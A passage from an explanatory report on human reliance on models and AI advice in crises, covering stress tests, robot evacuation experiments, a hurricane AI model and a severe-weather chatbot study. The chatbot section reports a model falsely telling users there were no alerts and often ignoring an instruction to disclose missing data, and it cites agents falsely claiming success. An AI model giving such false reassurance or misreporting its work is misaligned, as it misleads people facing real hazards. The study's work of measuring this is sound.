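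Readers also could not check how the regulators had used unemployment and house prices to estimate loss rates. Some officials and bankers complained to GAO that the Federal Reserve had not explained these links, even to the banks. The Congressional Oversight Panel (2009), which monitored the bank rescue, praised an "unprecedented release of information" but noted that the regulators had published results only for the adverse scenario. Without the baseline results, readers could not see how much the losses depended on the state of the economy. Much later, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank Shares Rise Across the Industry on Fed News of Easier Stress*, the Federal Reserve was still promising to "begin to improve model transparency".

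Investors could judge how harsh the test was without relying on the models, by comparing its loan loss rate of 9.1% with the historical record. The worst two-year rate since 1921 was about 8.75%, in the Great Depression. Clark thinks this comparison supported the test's credibility even as unemployment caught up with the rate in the scenario, which he admits could have been more severe.

The Europeans disclosed more useful information in one respect. They published each bank's holdings of European government debt, so readers who distrusted the assumed losses could substitute their own. A reader who expected Greek bonds to lose half their value, for example, could apply that loss to a bank's whole holding. Readers could not make a similar correction for the risk of large withdrawals, because CEBS had not estimated it.

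Outsiders could also compare the American projections with what happened. Unemployment reached 10.0% at the end of 2009, slightly above the scenario's 9.7%, but house prices fell by only about 2% that year. GAO halved the projected two-year loss rates to get a rough benchmark for 2009. The banks lost 10.1% on credit cards, just above the benchmark of 9–10%, and 1.9% on ordinary mortgages, about half the benchmark of 3.5–4.25%. Card losses may depend mainly on unemployment and mortgage losses on house prices, which would explain the difference. The low mortgage losses therefore do not show that the model was too pessimistic.

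## Experiments on following machine advice under pressure

In the crises described so far, people who relied on models often had little time, a lot to lose and good reason to be afraid. We can't know whether ministers would have given the models less weight in March 2020 without the deadline. A laboratory experiment can test the effect of pressure by giving two groups the same advice and putting only one of them under pressure, but some of the best-known studies have no comparison group without pressure. The evidence suggests that a tight deadline makes people rely on a machine slightly more in some tasks and less in others. The evidence on how fear affects reliance is much weaker.

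### A robot in a staged fire

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would follow a robot out of a building that seemed to be on fire. The Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. Volunteers, most of them college students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. Half of the 26 people in the main experiment had just seen it navigate badly, for instance by going into the wrong room and driving in circles.

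The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through, and all 26 followed its directions.

The team also tested variants with other volunteers. In one, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. In another, it pointed towards a dark room blocked by furniture during the emergency. Some people still followed it, although volunteers did begin to question the robot when it made obvious mistakes during the fire. These variants were small, since the whole study had only 42 volunteers.

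The experiment cannot show that urgency made people rely on the robot, because every participant saw the smoke. A comparison group that saw no smoke might have followed the robot out just as readily. The 26 out of 26 result is also less decisive than it sounds, because only 13 of the participants had seen the robot perform badly. If 80% of such people would follow it, a sample of 13 would still all do so about one time in 18.

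Following the robot may have been reasonable. The volunteers were in a building that someone else had just led them through, the way they had come in was full of smoke, and a machine built for emergencies was pointing to another exit. A robot that failed to find a conference room could still have had correct information about the fire exits. The volunteers also knew they were in some kind of experiment, so some may have guessed the danger was not real.

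The research team suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure" whom people were more likely to trust under time pressure. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiment did not test it.

Real evacuations show that both following and ignoring instructions can be dangerous. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) notes that people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation of the World Trade Center began in 1993. During the 2001 attack, loudspeaker announcements told people to return to their desks. A robot that people obey would have helped in 1993, but in 2001 it could have done the same harm as the announcements.

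### Simulated emergencies with different results

Other experiments by members of the same group found that people readily abandon a robot that makes mistakes. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, asked online participants to find their way out of a virtual maze twice, with or without a robot guide. Some could earn a bonus for getting out quickly, and others had to get out within a set time to "survive". In the first round the robot went straight to the exit, took a roundabout route or stopped in a corner with no exit. When it performed poorly, the share of people who said they trusted it fell by 53%, and trust correlated closely with whether they chose to use it again (0.745). All participants were under time pressure, so a deadline alone does not make people keep trusting a robot that guides them badly.

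Nayyar and Wagner (2020), in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, ran a larger online simulation with 480 people. A robot guided each participant to a meeting room, either directly or on a detour that included a figure of eight. An emergency then began, with a 40-second countdown on the screen. In some versions the robot led the way to an exit, while in others a series of stationary robots pointed towards it. Some participants also saw a crowd running the other way. This is the share who went where the robots directed them:

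| | One robot leads the way | Several robots point |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No earlier mistake, crowd runs the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake, crowd runs the other way | 12% | 3% |

Every version used the same countdown, so this experiment cannot measure the effect of urgency either. But under that same deadline, the share of people who relied on the machine ranged from almost none to three quarters, depending on what the machine did and what everyone else was doing. The idea that emergencies simply make people obey machines cannot explain this variation.

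*Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) followed up on the version in which only 12% had followed the robot, adding a short message on the robot that asked people to follow it. With the message "because I am a robot", which gives no real reason, 25% followed, but this increase was not statistically significant. The share rose significantly, to 32% with "because I am an emergency robot" and 44% with "because I know the closest exit", although the 12% came from the earlier experiment rather than from a group recruited at the same time. The two exits were equally far away, so the most persuasive message was also misleading. A much longer explanation persuaded no more people than a short one and added about seven and a half seconds to the evacuation.

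Everyone followed the robot in the staged fire, but many people ignored it on a screen. Real smoke may have frightened people more than a countdown could. The staged fire also had a physical robot, no crowd and mostly student volunteers, and any of these could explain part of the gap.

Repeating the staged fire would help, but it is hard to do because a fake emergency has to be convincing without putting anyone in danger, and news of the experiment spreads across a university campus within days. Wagner reports that his laboratory's physical experiments to check its simulations had "mixed results". In the only physical test he knew of from another group, the robot influenced about 12% of evacuees to follow it.

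His group has since tried other approaches. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes a virtual-reality system intended to feel more threatening than an ordinary screen. In *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) ran a physical evacuation with 14 people, but used it to predict how evacuees move rather than to test whether danger makes them more trusting.

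### Pathologists with ten seconds to decide

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) is a cleaner test of time pressure, from medicine. In the study, 28 pathology professionals, most with more than 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images. They first judged the images on their own and then, at least two weeks later, judged them again with an AI system's estimate beside each one. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

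| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Weight of advice | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Cases where bad advice overturned a correct judgement | 7% | 7% |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

Time pressure significantly increased the weight of advice, by 0.06. The AI also improved accuracy overall. The countdown did not make people abandon correct judgements more often, but when they did, they ended up further from the truth. This last finding is tentative because it compares only 19 cases with 19 others.

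The increase in reliance, which Rosbach and colleagues treat as a bias, may have been sensible. The best weight on advice depends on one's own error as well as the adviser's. The countdown made the pathologists' unaided errors about 13% larger, or about 27% larger in variance, and did not affect the AI's errors. If 0.48 was the right weight without the countdown and the errors were independent, the right weight with it was 0.54, which is what the study found. The exact match is luck, since nobody knows whether 0.48 was right. Still, an increase of about this size is appropriate when time pressure makes people this much less accurate and leaves the AI's accuracy unchanged.

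It is also possible that the pathologists did not rely more on the AI. The study used a modified weight of advice, which divides the distance between the first and final estimates by the sum of that distance and the distance from the final estimate to the advice. Suppose a pathologist says 40% in the first round, the AI says 60%, and two weeks later she ignores the AI, looks again and says 50%. Her weight is 10/(10 + 10), or 0.5. If she says 30% instead, she has moved away from the advice, but her weight is still 10/(10 + 30), or 0.25. Rushed people give less consistent answers, which alone could raise the measure.

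In a regression, which does take account of direction, the AI's figure also carried more weight under time pressure (0.48, up from 0.41). But the AI's estimate and a careful second look at the image both tend to be close to the truth, so they would agree to some extent even if the pathologist ignored the AI. A group that judged the images twice without AI would have shown how much of the apparent influence came from this agreement.

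Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the study. The sample was small and came from an existing professional network. A countdown from ten created the time pressure, whereas pathologists are normally short of time because they have too many cases. No patient's life depended on the participants' answers.

### Do deadlines usually increase reliance?

Researchers disagree about how strong the wider evidence is. *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a measure of how much of their work people hand over to AI, calls the evidence that time pressure increases reliance on external tools "robust" and cites seven studies. In its own experiment, 20 people had one hour to build a web application and another 20 had four hours. The experiment was meant to validate the measure, which would pass if it gave higher scores to the one-hour group. This test assumed that deadlines increase reliance,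 so higher scores in that group would be weak evidence that they do.

Rosbach and colleagues describe earlier findings as mixed. They report that Rice and colleagues found in 2008 that people depended more on automation when time was short, while Rieger and Manzey found in 2022 that people relied on it less. One study of AI-assisted predictions of students' performance found that people with less time stayed closer to the AI's figure. Another, on consumers' judgements of prices, found that time pressure did not significantly change how much an initial number influenced them. A student experiment on financial decisions also found that a time limit had no significant effect on how often people took advice, but the timed questions always came second, so practice may have hidden an effect.

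The disagreement may arise partly because taking advice also requires time. A pathologist can read the AI's percentage in a second, but estimating it from hundreds of cells takes much longer, so a countdown favours relying on the AI. People facing a deadline may skip advice that fills a page or requires opening another program. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 emergency medical workers for *From 911 to Hospital* and heard concerns that AI would be unreliable or get in the way. They also cite research showing that people in medical emergencies often disregard tools that seem cumbersome or untrustworthy.

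The effect of time pressure probably also depends on whether it comes before or after the advice. Hou and colleagues cite studies in which people relied more on an AI's suggestion if they had little time to look at the problem before seeing it, and followed it less blindly if they had enough time to think afterwards. A health director who gets a model's forecast at five o'clock and must decide at six may have had all day to form her own estimate, but she has little time to think about the forecast.

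### Fear and stress

Time pressure is only one part of an emergency, and experiments can easily confuse its effects with those of the other parts. One recent experiment compared advice from humans and from AI systems in crisis and non-crisis scenarios, but set a time limit only in the crisis scenarios. If people took more advice in a crisis, either the crisis or the time limit could be the reason. Separating the two effects would require testing crisis scenarios without a time limit and non-crisis scenarios with one.

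Researchers often cite a 2012 paper by Francesca Gino, Alison Wood Brooks and Maurice Schweitzer to support the claim that fear makes people take advice. The paper reported eight experiments and concluded that anxious people seek and use more advice. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report where the data in their joint papers came from, Brooks and Schweitzer both say that they do not have the data needed to reproduce any of the eight. They say that Gino was involved in collecting the data for five, and that they do not know whether she was for the other three. Because the co-authors cannot check the results, the paper should not count as evidence either way, though their answers do not show that the results are wrong. Rosbach and colleagues still cite it to support the idea that less confident people seek more advice.

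Other research on stress is less direct. Hou and colleagues describe a simulated heart emergency in which paramedics under high stress carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps as well as usual, but communicated less well and remembered less of the case. This suggests that a frightened official might follow a familiar procedure correctly but fail to notice that it does not fit the situation. That would lead to too much deference if the procedure is to follow a model, and could lead to too little if it is to wait for laboratory confirmation. This is only an inference, because the paramedics were not taking advice from a machine.

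Simulated life-or-death decisions do not settle the question either. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people decide, with advice from a robot, whether uncertain images showed enemy fighters or civilians. In the first experiment, whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no difference to people's trust. Because this comparison varied only how the robot was presented, it does not show whether fear changes how much people trust the advice.

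### When mistakes cost money

Emergencies also raise the stakes, and there is better evidence on the effect of stakes, at least for small sums of money. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants faced six difficult questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers either chose questions that their AI system nearly always got wrong or showed people incorrect answers written in advance. In three of the experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten for each wrong one.

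The table gives the share of questions that people declined to answer, first without AI advice and then with it:

| Study | How people got the advice | No payment | Payment for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request, from a live AI system | 36% → 6% | not tested |
| 1b | On request, from prepared answers | 44% → 3% | not tested |
| 2 | On request | 17% → 1% | 21% → 2% |
| 3 | On request, with frequent reminders of any payment | 32% → 2% | 41% → 8% |
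| 4 | Automatically | 35% → 1% | 39% → 7% |

Under these payments, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is better than even. People with access to the AI answered nearly every question even when they were paid, but were right only 14–17% of the time. They were also much more confident. In the second study, which asked about confidence, the average confidence of unpaid participants rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 when AI advice was available.

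But payment did make people rely on the AI less. In the third study, they asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and correct answers among those with AI access rose from 11% to 16%. Marcoccia and colleagues had expected the AI to weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to decline, but found no sign of this. Payment increased that willingness by similar amounts with and without AI in the third study, though not in the second.

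We can learn little from these experiments about how often people are wrong to trust AI in general. The participants could not easily have known that the researchers had picked questions to make the AI fail, and some stronger AI systems the researchers tried often got all but the hardest question right. More troubling, participants who saw a confident-looking answer almost never said "I don't know", even when saying it would have saved them money. In a crisis, an official who would otherwise delay an irreversible decision or prepare for a wide range of outcomes might not do so once a model supplies a number.

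None of the five experiments varied urgency. The closest evidence comes from experiments by Shaw and Nave in 2026, which Marcoccia and colleagues summarise. People who consulted an AI that made mistakes became less accurate but more confident, and neither payment nor time pressure eliminated this. Because the pattern does not depend on an emergency, people may enter a crisis already inclined to accept a machine's answer. The crisis could then strengthen or weaken that inclination, since a deadline leaves less time to check the answer while higher stakes give people more reason to check it.

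## AI advice in severe weather: hurricane models and chatbots

In most of those experiments, participants had little way of knowing how good the machine's advice was. But forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, who have used an AI model from Google DeepMind since 2025, can look up how far off its forecasts have been at each lead time. Someone who asks a chatbot about a hurricane has no such record, and the chatbot may not have the official warnings.

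### How the hurricane model produces many tracks

A hurricane's track depends mostly on global air currents, while its intensity depends on small-scale processes around its core. Forecasters have traditionally used coarse global models for track and detailed local ones for intensity. Both kinds solve the equations of physics on supercomputers. DeepMind's model, WeatherNext, forecasts track and intensity together, and it learns from past weather instead of solving those equations. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), a summary of a paper published in Nature that August, describes the method, which in outline has four steps.

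1. Train the model on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and the records of nearly 5,000 past storms.
2. Give it the current state of the atmosphere. It predicts the next state, then uses that prediction to produce the one after, up to 15 days ahead.
3. Repeat the forecast many times with small random variations. Each run gives a different track and strength, and forecasters call the whole set an ensemble.
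4. Count the results. If 300 of 1,000 runs bring hurricane-force winds to a town, the estimated probability is 30%.

A single run takes less than a minute, so DeepMind could go from 50 runs per forecast in 2025 to 1,000 in 2026. The extra runs make a forecast more likely to include rare outcomes. If a storm has a 1% chance of suddenly strengthening, 50 runs will miss that outcome about 60% of the time, while 1,000 runs should include it about ten times.

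The spread of the tracks indicates how uncertain the forecast is, but it can't reveal a mistake that all 1,000 runs share. To find such mistakes, somebody has to compare the forecasts with real storms.

### How the Center checks every forecast

Every six hours while a storm is active, the Center forecasts the storm's position and maximum wind speed at eight lead times from 12 hours to five days. After the season, staff work out where each storm went and how strong it was, then measure each forecast's error. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for 2025.

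They also compare the errors with those of a simple baseline, which projects a storm from its current behaviour and the history of past storms. They call the result skill:

skill = 100 × (baseline's error − forecast's error) / baseline's error.

Comparing forecasts with a baseline helps to distinguish a hard season from bad forecasting. In 2025 the official five-day forecasts of Atlantic storms' wind speeds missed by 20.4 knots on average, compared with 13.6 over the previous five years. But the baseline's error nearly doubled, from 19.9 to 37.8 knots, in a year when an unusually large share of forecasts involved rapid strengthening. The official forecasts' skill, the percentage by which their error was smaller than the baseline's, therefore rose from 32% to 46%. British ministers had no comparable figures for the epidemic models when Omicron arrived.

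Cangialosi and colleagues compare models on the same set of forecasts, so a model can't score better by being unavailable for the hardest storms. They also use only output that forecasters could have had before their deadline, three hours after the start of each forecast cycle.

The Center's public maps also use this record. They show a cone around the forecast track, made of circles sized to contain two thirds of the official forecast errors from the past five years. In 2026, the Atlantic circle for five days ahead had a radius of 200 nautical miles (about 370 kilometres). Past errors include those caused by flaws in the models' structure, so the cone covers some of the structural uncertainty that a model's own range leaves out. But the circles are the same size for every storm in a basin that season, however hard the storm is to forecast, and by design the storm's centre should fall outside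 them about a third of the time.

### Where the model did better and worse

These are average errors for 2025 from Cangialosi and colleagues' report. Each cell lists the official forecast's error first and the error of DeepMind's ensemble average second.

| | One day ahead | Three days ahead | Five days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track (nautical miles) | 31.1 / 26.4 | 81.4 / 66.5 | 168.5 / 173.1 |
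| Eastern Pacific track (nautical miles) | 27.3 / 27.5 | 52.6 / 45.3 | 111.9 / 87.3 |
| Atlantic intensity (knots) | 9.3 / 9.4 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 20.4 / 21.9 |
| Eastern Pacific intensity (knots) | 7.9 / 8.6 | 10.5 / 12.9 | 14.2 / 16.7 |

DeepMind's model was more accurate than the Center on most track forecasts, by up to 18% in the Atlantic and 27% in the eastern Pacific, but slightly less accurate on Atlantic track at five days. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the Center's in the Atlantic and less accurate at all eight lead times in the eastern Pacific. The comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific because the model was not yet available. The five-day Atlantic figures come from only 59 forecasts, many of them for the same few storms, so a difference of five miles means very little.

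The Nature paper tested the model mainly on storms from 2023 and 2024. Google DeepMind reports that the model's three-day forecasts have average errors of about 100 kilometres for track and 11 knots for intensity, and calculates that they are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026) gives the five-day track error as 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for a leading physics-based ensemble.

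According to the Center's figures, the model's three-day errors in live use in 2025, averaged over both basins, were about 105 kilometres for track and 14 knots for intensity. The track result therefore held up well and the intensity result less so, although the Atlantic storms that year were unusually hard to forecast.

Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), an analysis by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, covers the 2026 season in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. DeepMind's track forecasts were better than the Center's by as much as 30% at five days. Its intensity forecasts only matched the Center's and were worse than those of HCCA, a blend of models that the Center uses. These figures include no Atlantic hurricanes, because the only one that year, Isaias, struck in October, according to *Hurricane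 season wrap-up* (2026) from NOAA, the Center's parent agency.

The people checking the model are not entirely independent of it. John Cangialosi and Jonathan Martinez, the first two names on the Center's report, also co-wrote the Nature paper, as did James Franklin, the former Center official who supplied Lowry's data. This matters less than it would for a more subjective assessment, because the forecast errors are distances and differences in wind speed that others can recalculate.

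One model's good record does not extend to AI forecasting in general. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts also runs an AI model, which predicted storm tracks very well in 2025 but showed essentially no skill on intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). The centre's own researchers, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, acknowledge in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (2026) that AI models persistently underestimate how strong storms will get. Their correction cut the model's intensity error to a third in tests on 2025 storms. Without it, a forecaster who had learned to trust the model on a storm's path could have badly underestimated the winds.

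### How forecasters use it beside other models

Forecasters at the Center treat DeepMind's output as one source among several. In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Dan Brown, the Center's operations chief, says the Center added the model to some of its blends in 2026. The simplest blend is an average. Another, HCCA, weights each model by its past performance and is designed to correct the models' known biases.

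Blending the best model with a worse one can improve a forecast if their mistakes are different enough. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 had only two models, DeepMind's and the GFS, for an Atlantic storm three days away. The GFS, an American physics-based model, had a typical error of 129 nautical miles, nearly twice DeepMind's. If the two models' errors were independent, the best blend would still give the GFS a weight of about 0.2. That weight falls to zero once the correlation between the errors reaches roughly 0.5.

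In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett argues that AI and physics-based models make different types of errors, which is a good reason to use both. But the models are not fully independent. Both start from observations of the same atmosphere, and Brown points out that developers trained the AI models on a baseline built with physics-based ones.

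Hogsett also says that the official forecast is more skilful than any individual model, but his colleagues' figures show that DeepMind's model was more accurate for Atlantic storm tracks up to four days ahead in 2025. The official forecasters could have matched that accuracy by copying the model's output, so did they defer to it too little?

They had reason to hold back, because a model's forecast can shift sharply from one run to the next. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had the smallest errors overall, but they shifted back and forth at first while the Center's moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. A county that starts an evacuation, calls it off six hours later and then starts again may do worse than one with a slightly less accurate but steadier forecast. According to Local 10, the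 Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for steadier forecasts.

That is a strong argument for the last two days before landfall, when the Center issues its warnings and people have to act on them. It is weaker at five days, when fewer costly decisions depend on the forecast and DeepMind's advantage in 2026 was largest. Forecasters probably gave the model too little weight at that range, but the mistake was reasonable. They had only one season of live results by then, and in the Atlantic the model had been slightly worse than they were at five days.

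Forecasters have been drawing on the model, so comparing it with the official forecast also understates how much it has helped. Before Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica in October 2025, the Center's track forecast four days ahead was only 11 nautical miles off, according to NOAA slides. DeepMind's was the best individual model for that storm. Hogsett says its guidance is very valuable but that traditional models did better in other cases.

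The Center partly deferred to AI models when forecasting Isaias under a deadline. In early October 2026, physics-based models favoured a weaker, slower storm heading for Louisiana or Mississippi, while AI models pointed further east. EconoTimes reports that on the morning of 7 October the Center moved its track east, but not as far as DeepMind's. It issued watches for parts of the coast partly because some of the eastern forecasts showed a stronger storm arriving sooner. Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, on the evening of 9 October, with winds of 105 mph.

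DeepMind's model had been close on both time and place. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) cites an analysis that found the model's landfall time was accurate to within a few hours three days ahead, while two leading physics-based ensembles were at least a day late. (The analysis comes from a company that Hogsett founded after leaving the Center, where he had led the adoption of AI models.) But the Center's blended forecast did better on Isaias's strength, according to its director, Michael Brennan, in NPR's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026). Giving the model more weight would have improved the forecast of the storm's path, but perhaps not of its strength. The watches mattered more than the exact position of the line, because they prepared people for the eastern forecasts before the Center had fully accepted those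 forecasts.

Forecasters can't check how the model arrives at a forecast. Lowry told NPR that nobody knows why such a model gets a forecast right or wrong, and Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, said this made him "a little uncomfortable". Frequently checking forecasts against what storms did is a good substitute for an explanation as long as the next storm resembles those in the record. It protects much less against a storm that behaves in a way absent from the model's training data. In that case, a specialist studying live aircraft and satellite data may notice something wrong.

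### Chatbots with and without official alerts

Kadharmoideen Fadurudeen, an independent researcher, built an assistant called Stormwise that advises people on preparing for severe weather. It looks up current conditions and official alerts, then passes them to Claude, a language model from Anthropic, which writes the advice. When he tested a version without the alerts during a flash flood warning in Tucson, Arizona, its response stated that there were no alerts, although the National Weather Service had issued two.

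*False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) replayed real weather situations through several versions of the assistant to find out how often this happens. The study had four steps.

1. Record real alerts. From 19 to 23 October 2026, a program checked 61 American cities and six foreign ones every ten minutes. It had to save the alerts as they appeared, because the official feed it used is meant for current ones.
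2. Turn the records into fixed cases. There were 69 with an active alert, 32 American cases with none, and 16 from places that the Weather Service does not cover.
3. Run each case through five versions, all using the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.
4. Read the answers to the alert cases and label them by hand, without seeing which version had produced each one. An answer counted as false reassurance if it denied that there was an alert or a hazard.

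The full Stormwise version had the alerts and detailed instructions. Among these was a sentence telling the model that if there were no alerts it should say so briefly and not invent urgency. Other versions had a neutral prompt without that sentence, and either received the alerts or did not. These are the results:

| Version | False reassurance during alerts | Any alarm on quiet days | Moderate or greater alarm on quiet days |
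|---|---|---|---|
| Full Stormwise, with alerts | 0% (0 of 66) | 0% | 0% |
| Alerts, neutral prompt | 0% (0 of 69) | 87.5% | 3.1% |
| No alerts, neutral prompt | 37.7% (26 of 69) | 96.9% | 46.9% |
| No alerts, instruction to disclose this | 44.9% (31 of 69) | 100% | 46.9% |

The fifth version received only a question about how to prepare in a named place. In all 69 alert cases, it asked what the user was preparing for, so it gave neither reassurance nor help.

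Supplying the alerts greatly reduced false reassurance. With the same neutral prompt, there were 26 cases in which the model gave false reassurance only without the alerts, and none in which it did so only with them. The falsely reassuring answers described calm conditions or told the user that there was no immediate threat, but unlike in Tucson, none directly denied that an alert existed. A user could easily mistake such an answer for a considered judgement about the danger, when the model had no information about the alert.

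Instructing the model to disclose that it had no access to live alerts did not solve the problem. Only 12 of the 69 answers included the disclosure. The share of answers that reassured the user rose from 37.7% to 44.9%. That rise could easily be chance (p = 0.40), so the instruction may not have made matters worse, but there is no sign that it helped. The 44.9% may be too low, because Fadurudeen classified answers that both made the disclosure and reassured the user as disclosures.

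The model mostly failed to follow the instruction, so the result is evidence more about the instruction than about disclosure itself. One possible reason is that the model had to fill in fields for the main concern, its severity and the steps to take, which may have left no obvious place for a warning about missing data. Fadurudeen cites another study in which an instruction to be open about failures cut AI agents' false claims of success from 22.8% to 9.3%. Those agents' tools had visibly failed, whereas the weather assistant got no error message or other sign in its input that alerts were missing.

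On quiet days, the model with alert data and a neutral prompt raised some alarm in 28 of the 32 cases (87.5%), but 27 of those alarms were only "minor". Adding the single sentence about not inventing urgency cut the rate to 31.3%. Removing that sentence from the full Stormwise instructions hardly changed the rate, so something else in them was also keeping it low.

The version without alerts gave a warning of moderate or greater severity in nearly half the quiet cases. Its users would have had little reason to take either its warnings or its reassurance seriously. It is less certain whether repeated false alarms would make people ignore later warnings. Fadurudeen cites one study in which people responded differently in counties with more false tornado alarms, and another that found fears of a "cry wolf" effect may be exaggerated.

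### How far to trust the chatbot study

The result for the full Stormwise version needs the most caution. Fadurudeen built the system, entered it for a prize, and labelled every answer himself. On his first reading, he marked 6 of the full version's 66 answers (9.1%) as false reassurance. He then wrote more detailed categories, and under these the figure fell to zero. He discloses all this and applied the new categories to every version, but a second person might have labelled some answers differently.

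The main contrast remains under a stricter definition that also counts answers that acknowledged an alert but played it down. The rates are then 4.5% for full Stormwise and 1.4% for alerts with a neutral prompt, compared with 48% without alerts and 49% with the instruction to disclose. Under the original definition, the result of zero out of 66 answers is still compatible with a true rate of up to 5.5%.

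The cases were also fairly mild. None of the alerts had the Weather Service's highest rating, "extreme", and only nine were "severe". Tornadoes, hurricanes, heatwaves and wildfires were almost or entirely absent. The computer recording the alerts was in sleep mode for 77% of the period, so it probably missed many short-lived warnings, such as those for tornadoes and flash floods. A calm answer during a minor coastal advisory is a mistake, but it is much less dangerous than one during a tornado warning.

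The 37.7% is also not an estimate of how often popular chatbots give false reassurance, because the study tested one model in one system and many popular chatbots can search the web. Fadurudeen assessed only whether the advice recognised the danger, not whether it was any good.

Access to live data also brought problems. An early version of the dataset contained ten tsunami warnings that turned out to be tests, and the working assistant had no filter to stop it from presenting such tests as real warnings. In three of the 69 alert cases, the full version returned nothing, probably because the answers exceeded its length limit. Complicated situations need longer answers, so a limit like this can leave people without advice when several hazards occur together.

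Fadurudeen's own measurements almost misled him. In a 16-case pilot, the instruction to disclose appeared to eliminate false reassurance. Later, an automated phrase search of the answers seemed to show that the instruction had cut it from 21.7% to 5.8%, but the search had caught only 4 of the 57 cases he found by reading. A developer who relied on either test would have released an assistant that still told many people under an official alert that conditions looked calm.

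### An AI-made wind graphic during Isaias

An expert or official between the AI and the public can catch the AI's mistakes, but only if that person knows enough to recognise them. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) describes a county emergency manager who used a chatbot to make a graphic, which he published during Isaias, showing where a "sting jet" of high winds might threaten the Alabama coast. The graphic was wrong. A meteorologist noticed and phoned Laura Myers, director of the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety.

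Myers said that the manager wanted people to focus on the risk in his county, and that the chatbot "did what he wanted it to do". If so, the manager had chosen his message before he asked, much as some officials settle on a policy and then look for a model to cite. He still deferred to the chatbot on the details of the winds. Anyone who trusted the graphic because it came from the county was also deferring to the chatbot, probably without knowing it.

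This is a single secondhand case, so it can't show how common such errors are. Bittle reports that most emergency agencies forbid staff to use generative AI, but that Myers and most other experts think many already do. Their use of it is understandable, because emergency managers often write in jargon and leave out things the public needs to know. A chatbot could help a great deal in rewording a warning that a meteorologist has already checked. But drawing a new wind map is a forecasting task, and there was no record of how well the chatbot did it.

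The same week, specialists at the Hurricane Center were comparing DeepMind's tracks with those of other models and with observations of the storm. They did not always make the forecast more accurate, as the track errors show. But they knew the model's usual errors and could give its intensity forecasts less weight than its track forecasts. The county manager had no comparable error figures for his chatbot, and the meteorologist saw the graphic only after it was public.

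People can also see a good model's forecasts without an expert to interpret them. Google DeepMind publishes its storm tracks on a public website, though it refers users to their national weather service for official warnings. During Lowell, a Kauai resident could have watched the predicted path swing back and forth, and would have had to guess whether the latest change was a real shift towards the island or would disappear in the next run.

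## What the cases share and where they differ

In nearly all the cases so far, people gave a model at least some weight, even if too little. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, by contrast, Japanese officials had hourly forecasts of where the radioactive plume would go but ignored them when deciding whom to evacuate.

### The Fukushima forecasts

SPEEDI was a computer system that predicted how the wind would carry radioactive material. It normally calculated doses from data on how much a reactor was releasing. The earthquake cut off those data, so the operators assumed a token release of one becquerel an hour and sent the resulting maps to government agencies. The maps showed where the plume would go but not how dangerous it would be.

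No agency used SPEEDI's maps to plan the evacuation, because officials thought maps without real doses were useless. The head of the Nuclear Safety Commission, Haruki Madarame, called them no better than "a mere weather report", according to the environmental group Bellona (2011). SPEEDI's operators replied that he had misunderstood what the system was for. The government instead ordered out people within 3 kilometres of the plant, and then those within 10.

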